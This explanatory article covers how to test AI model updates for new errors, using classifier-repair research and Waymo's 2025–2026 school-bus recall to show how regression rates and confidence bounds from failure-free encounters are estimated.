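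Margin-preserving training corrected slightly more failures on the original classes, and the error on all 1,000 classes was almost the same, at 32.76 percent compared with 32.88. But the error on the 500 new classes must have risen from about 37.4 to 40.8 percent, since ImageNet's test set has the same number of images for each class. A second version of the method lowered the negative flip rate slightly further, to 6.02 percent, but its overall error was 34.12 percent. If a car maker added a "walking frame" class to repair a failure, the method could make the classifier less accurate on that class.

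### Which images to hold out

A release test should run the deployed checkpoint and the updated model on the same labelled images and compare them one by one. For an object detector, a negative flip is a labelled object that the old version found and the new one misses or assigns to the wrong class. The test must also count new false boxes, which have no labelled object to match. No single set of images covers everything that can go wrong, so developers need several:

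- New examples of the repaired failure, from drives that supplied no images for the repair, to check that the repair works more widely.
- A large random sample of ordinary driving, to estimate the negative flip rate in normal use.
- Failures from earlier repairs, which could return.
- Rare and dangerous situations, with enough examples of each, because a random sample would contain very few.
- Altered copies of images that the old model handles reliably, for instance with added noise or fog.

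The altered copies matter because an update can make a model more robust on average but less robust on particular images. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) found in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* that adversarial attacks could cause errors in a new model on some images where no attack could in the old one, even though the new model was more robust on average.

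If developers keep adjusting a rejected update until it passes, they have tuned it to the test images and need new ones.

### A separate limit for each kind of error

The negative flip rate counts a van mistaken for a truck as heavily as a missed pedestrian. An update that causes 100 negative flips, including 40 missed pedestrians, could be far more dangerous than one that causes 300, including two missed pedestrians.

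A risk table in the National Institute of Informatics' *eAIプロジェクト 自動運転の安全性に向けたAI修正技術*, a Japanese presentation on repairing AI for safer driving, rates errors by their consequences. Mistaking a pedestrian ahead for a motorcyclist has risk level 5 because the car may not brake and may hit the person. Mistaking a motorcyclist close behind for a pedestrian has risk level 3 because the car may brake needlessly and cause a rear-end collision. In the example, a 4 percent rate of the first error is acceptable, but a 35 percent rate of the second is not.

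Setting a separate limit for each kind of error, with the strictest limits for errors that could injure someone, avoids two problems with multiplying each flip by its risk level and adding up the results. First, the levels are only a ranking, and nothing shows that three errors at level 5 are as bad as five at level 3. Second, many corrections of harmless errors could offset a few deadly new errors in the total.

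The repair can use the same priorities. DistrRep, another method in the presentation, works out a separate repair for each type of error and combines these repairs by priority. This could reduce the bias towards easy repairs that Nakagawa and colleagues observed.

### What zero new errors can prove

During its search, NeuRecoverLite checks only a sample of the images the model already classifies correctly, usually 500 in the Fujitsu experiments. Changing the weights also affects images outside the sample and may cause new errors on some of them. Nakagawa and colleagues accept that preventing new errors on unknown data is inherently difficult, but they still see value in protecting known images, because a customer may want assurance that at least the known problems are solved.

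Developers can use a held-out random sample to put an upper limit on the negative flip rate, the share of images that the old model classified correctly and the repaired model gets wrong. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no flips in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After zero flips in 2,000 images, developers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 0.15 percent. To show at the same confidence that it is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 images with no flips. Neighbouring video frames are too similar to count as independent, so the number of separate scenes matters more than the number of frames.

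This calculation does not apply to the images used in the search, because the method chose the new weights to suit them. It also assumes that the sample resembles future use, so a clean result on daytime images gives no such limit for images taken in snow at night.

Developers also can't count on a monitor to catch the remaining flips. Yan and colleagues measured uncertainty with a deep ensemble and found that flipped images tended to have high uncertainty, but so did many others, so the measure did not clearly separate the two groups. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines the same problem in language models, using each version's confidence and the differences between versions, and reports that no signal worked universally.

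## Waymo's school-bus recall: checking a fix after release

The Fujitsu team tested its repairs on stored images. A fix for a fleet of cars also has to work on the road, in situations that no stored set contains. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has faced this problem publicly since 2025, when its cars drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo traces the original fault to how its cars decided to drive, and the public documents do not mention a perception failure. But developers would have to check a repair to an object detector in much the same way.

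### From the first reports to the recall

An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, a stop sign mounted on the side of the bus, while children get on or off. In Texas, drivers who approach a bus showing these signals must stop and remain stopped.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side while students were getting off. A media report of the incident led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to open an inquiry on 17 October. NHTSA noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so similar earlier incidents were likely.

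Waymo explains the failure in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company wrote and NHTSA published. The driving system has features that keep the car from blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions, and most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

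According to Waymo, the features for keeping out of the way had not caused this behaviour before the August release. The update therefore broke something that had worked, like a negative flip in a classifier.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October. On 30 October, the company decided to release a hotfix outside its normal schedule, and it updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In the new software, staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over moving out of the way. Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The filing recorded the defect and its remedy but involved no new software, since the cars had already been running the fix for more than three weeks.

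The recall report states that the hotfix passed validation but does not describe the tests. It also does not say whether the engineers changed written rules or retrained a network, and it does not link the fix to Waymo's usual loop of automated critic, retraining and simulation.

The August release may not explain every incident. Atlanta's schools had reported six incidents since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025), and any before the release must have had another cause. Waymo's engineers found the fault while investigating an increase in such events, which suggests that some had occurred earlier. If so, even a perfect repair of the August fault would only have returned the cars to their earlier failure rate.

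### Incidents after the fix

On 20 November 2025, the Austin Independent School District (ISD) told Waymo in a letter that its cars had illegally passed the district's school buses 19 times since the school year began, or about 1.5 times a week. According to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), five of these violations came after Waymo had assured the district in a 5 November letter that software updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet, because the rollout lasted until 17 November.

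KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as claiming that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. But the violations continued on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, when every car had the fix. By then the district's total was 24 violations, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

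The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency separate from NHTSA, describes the January incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In clear weather and daylight, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

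This failure differs from the one in the recall report. The car waited and asked for help, as a runtime monitor should make it do, but it received a wrong answer. Lukina and colleagues' adaptive monitor would be vulnerable to the same mistake because it treats every human label as correct.

The question suggests that the software could not interpret the bus's signals with confidence, but the NTSB does not say in its preliminary account what the perception system had detected. Waymo told Fox 7 Austin that it had collected data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions". Difficulty recognising the lights may therefore have been part of the later problem, though neither agency has reported this as a cause.

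On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had counted came after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for full deployment of the fix. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

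A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA's notice keeps the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny reported in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

### Dividing incidents by encounters

A fix can work fairly well even if most of the recorded incidents come after it. The faulty release reached most of the fleet about nine weeks before 17 November 2025, whereas nearly 51 weeks passed between that date and the recall query. To compare the two periods, one has to calculate

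failure rate = incidents / encounters with stopped school buses

Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 30 in the 36 school weeks after it. Sixty percent of the incidents came after the fix, but the weekly number fell from 2.2 to 0.8. If the cars met 1,000 stopped buses a week before the fix and 1,500 a week after it, the failure rate fell by three quarters, from 2.2 to 0.56 per 1,000 encounters.

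*Information Request ID PE25013-1* (NHTSA, 2025) required Waymo to state how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. The recall report does not give this figure, so outsiders can only make rough comparisons over time. In Austin, five more violations occurred in the roughly eight weeks after the district's letter. If holidays took up three of those weeks, the rate was about one per school week, compared with 1.5 before. At the old rate, five school weeks would produce 7.5 violations on average, and five or fewer about 24 percent of the time. The early Austin figures are therefore consistent with some improvement or none, but not with a complete fix.

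Peña's comparison with human drivers also requires the number of encounters. Austin ISD had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, about 290 times as many as to Waymo. If Waymo's cars accounted for one in 290 encounters with stopped buses, they were as likely to break the law as other vehicles, but if they accounted for one in 1,000, they were more than three times as likely.

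Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told Fox 7 Austin that about 98 percent of people who received a violation did not receive a second one. Comparing Waymo with these drivers is somewhat unfair because a fleet meets far more buses than one driver does. The comparison is still relevant because Waymo's cars share their software, so an uncorrected fault can recur in any of them.

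### When reporting changes

Publicity can raise the number of recorded incidents even as the cars improve. Suppose a fleet passes 40 stopped buses before a fix and 20 in an equal period afterwards. If people report a quarter of the incidents before the fix and three quarters afterwards because the problem is in the news, recorded incidents will rise from 10 to 15.

Austin's count should be less sensitive to publicity because every school bus there has cameras. An automated system picks out possible violations, and people review the footage before the district's police decide whether to issue a citation. In places without such cameras, the count depends more on whether someone happens to see a violation.

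Citations also miss some failures. Waymo found the first event it linked to the August fault through its own fleet monitoring, and the car received no citation. The lack of citations since March therefore doesn't establish that there have been no illegal passes.

If Waymo's statement is complete, it is still evidence of improvement. At the old rate, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations in the perhaps 20 school weeks between the end of March and the recall query. The cars may have met fewer buses than before, since Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because of flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. But the pause is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

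Such an improvement would not show that the November 2025 update was adequate. The Verge reported that Peña told a Senate hearing Waymo was developing further fixes and had already added some of them to its software. The recalled fault, mistakes by remote workers and any trouble with recognising lights may each have needed a separate repair. NHTSA could therefore find the original remedy insufficient even if Waymo is right that its cars have improved since March.

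### What 1,000 encounters without a failure can prove

When n test images produce no negative flips, the upper limit on the flip rate is about 3/n, and the same rule applies to encounters on the road. If the cars meet 1,000 stopped buses after an update and pass none illegally, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, or three illegal passes per 1,000 buses, at 95 percent confidence. One illegal pass would raise the limit to about 0.47 percent.

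Whether 1,000 encounters are enough depends on the failure rate before the fix. Suppose Waymo's cars in Austin encountered 1,000 stopped school buses a week when they averaged 1.5 violations a week. The failure rate would then be 0.15 percent, and an update that changed nothing would have about a 22 percent chance of producing 1,000 encounters without a failure. Waymo would need about 2,000 encounters without a failure to rule out the old rate, and about 20,000 to show that the new rate was at least ten times lower.

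Real encounters, like neighbouring video frames, are not fully independent. A car may meet the same bus at the same stop every morning, and a hundred successes there in good light are little evidence of how it will respond to a bus with different lights at dusk.

The evidence also applies only to the software version that produced it. Before August 2025, Waymo could have pointed to many safe encounters, but a change to the prediction method made those encounters a poor guide to the next release. Developers can replay recorded encounters with each new version as a regression test, and generate scenes that vary the position of the bus or the children. They still have to restart the count of on-road encounters after any change that could affect how the cars behave around buses.

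Waymo's gradual rollout offered a way to avoid some of these problems. For 12 days in November 2025, cars with the old software and cars with the new software were both on the road, so publicity and the school calendar affected both groups alike. In its information request, NHTSA asked for the software version in each incident, which would help to compare the groups. At Austin's average rate, however, only two or three violations would occur in 12 days even if the update did nothing. A longer comparison would be more informative, but it would keep cars with a known software fault driving near schoolchildren.

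### Restricting where the cars drive during a repair

A fleet operator can reduce the danger before it has a reliable fix by limiting where or when its cars drive. Austin ISD demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to. According to The Verge, Waymo did not commit to keeping its cars away from school buses while it collected data and tested changes.

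Waymo did restrict its cars in two later recalls. In April 2026, after problems with flooded roads, it tightened its weather-related controls and changed its maps, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. After its cars entered closed construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June, according to its recall report to NHTSA.

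The construction-zone repair did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into another construction zone, and six days later California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The ban will remain until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. The company also suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

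A restriction keeps cars away from the situations where they might fail, so a period without incidents is no evidence that the repair works. Waymo is continuing to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which can provide new encounters with these situations at less risk. To estimate the failure rate fairly, the company would have to count as a failure every time a specialist prevented the car from entering a construction zone.
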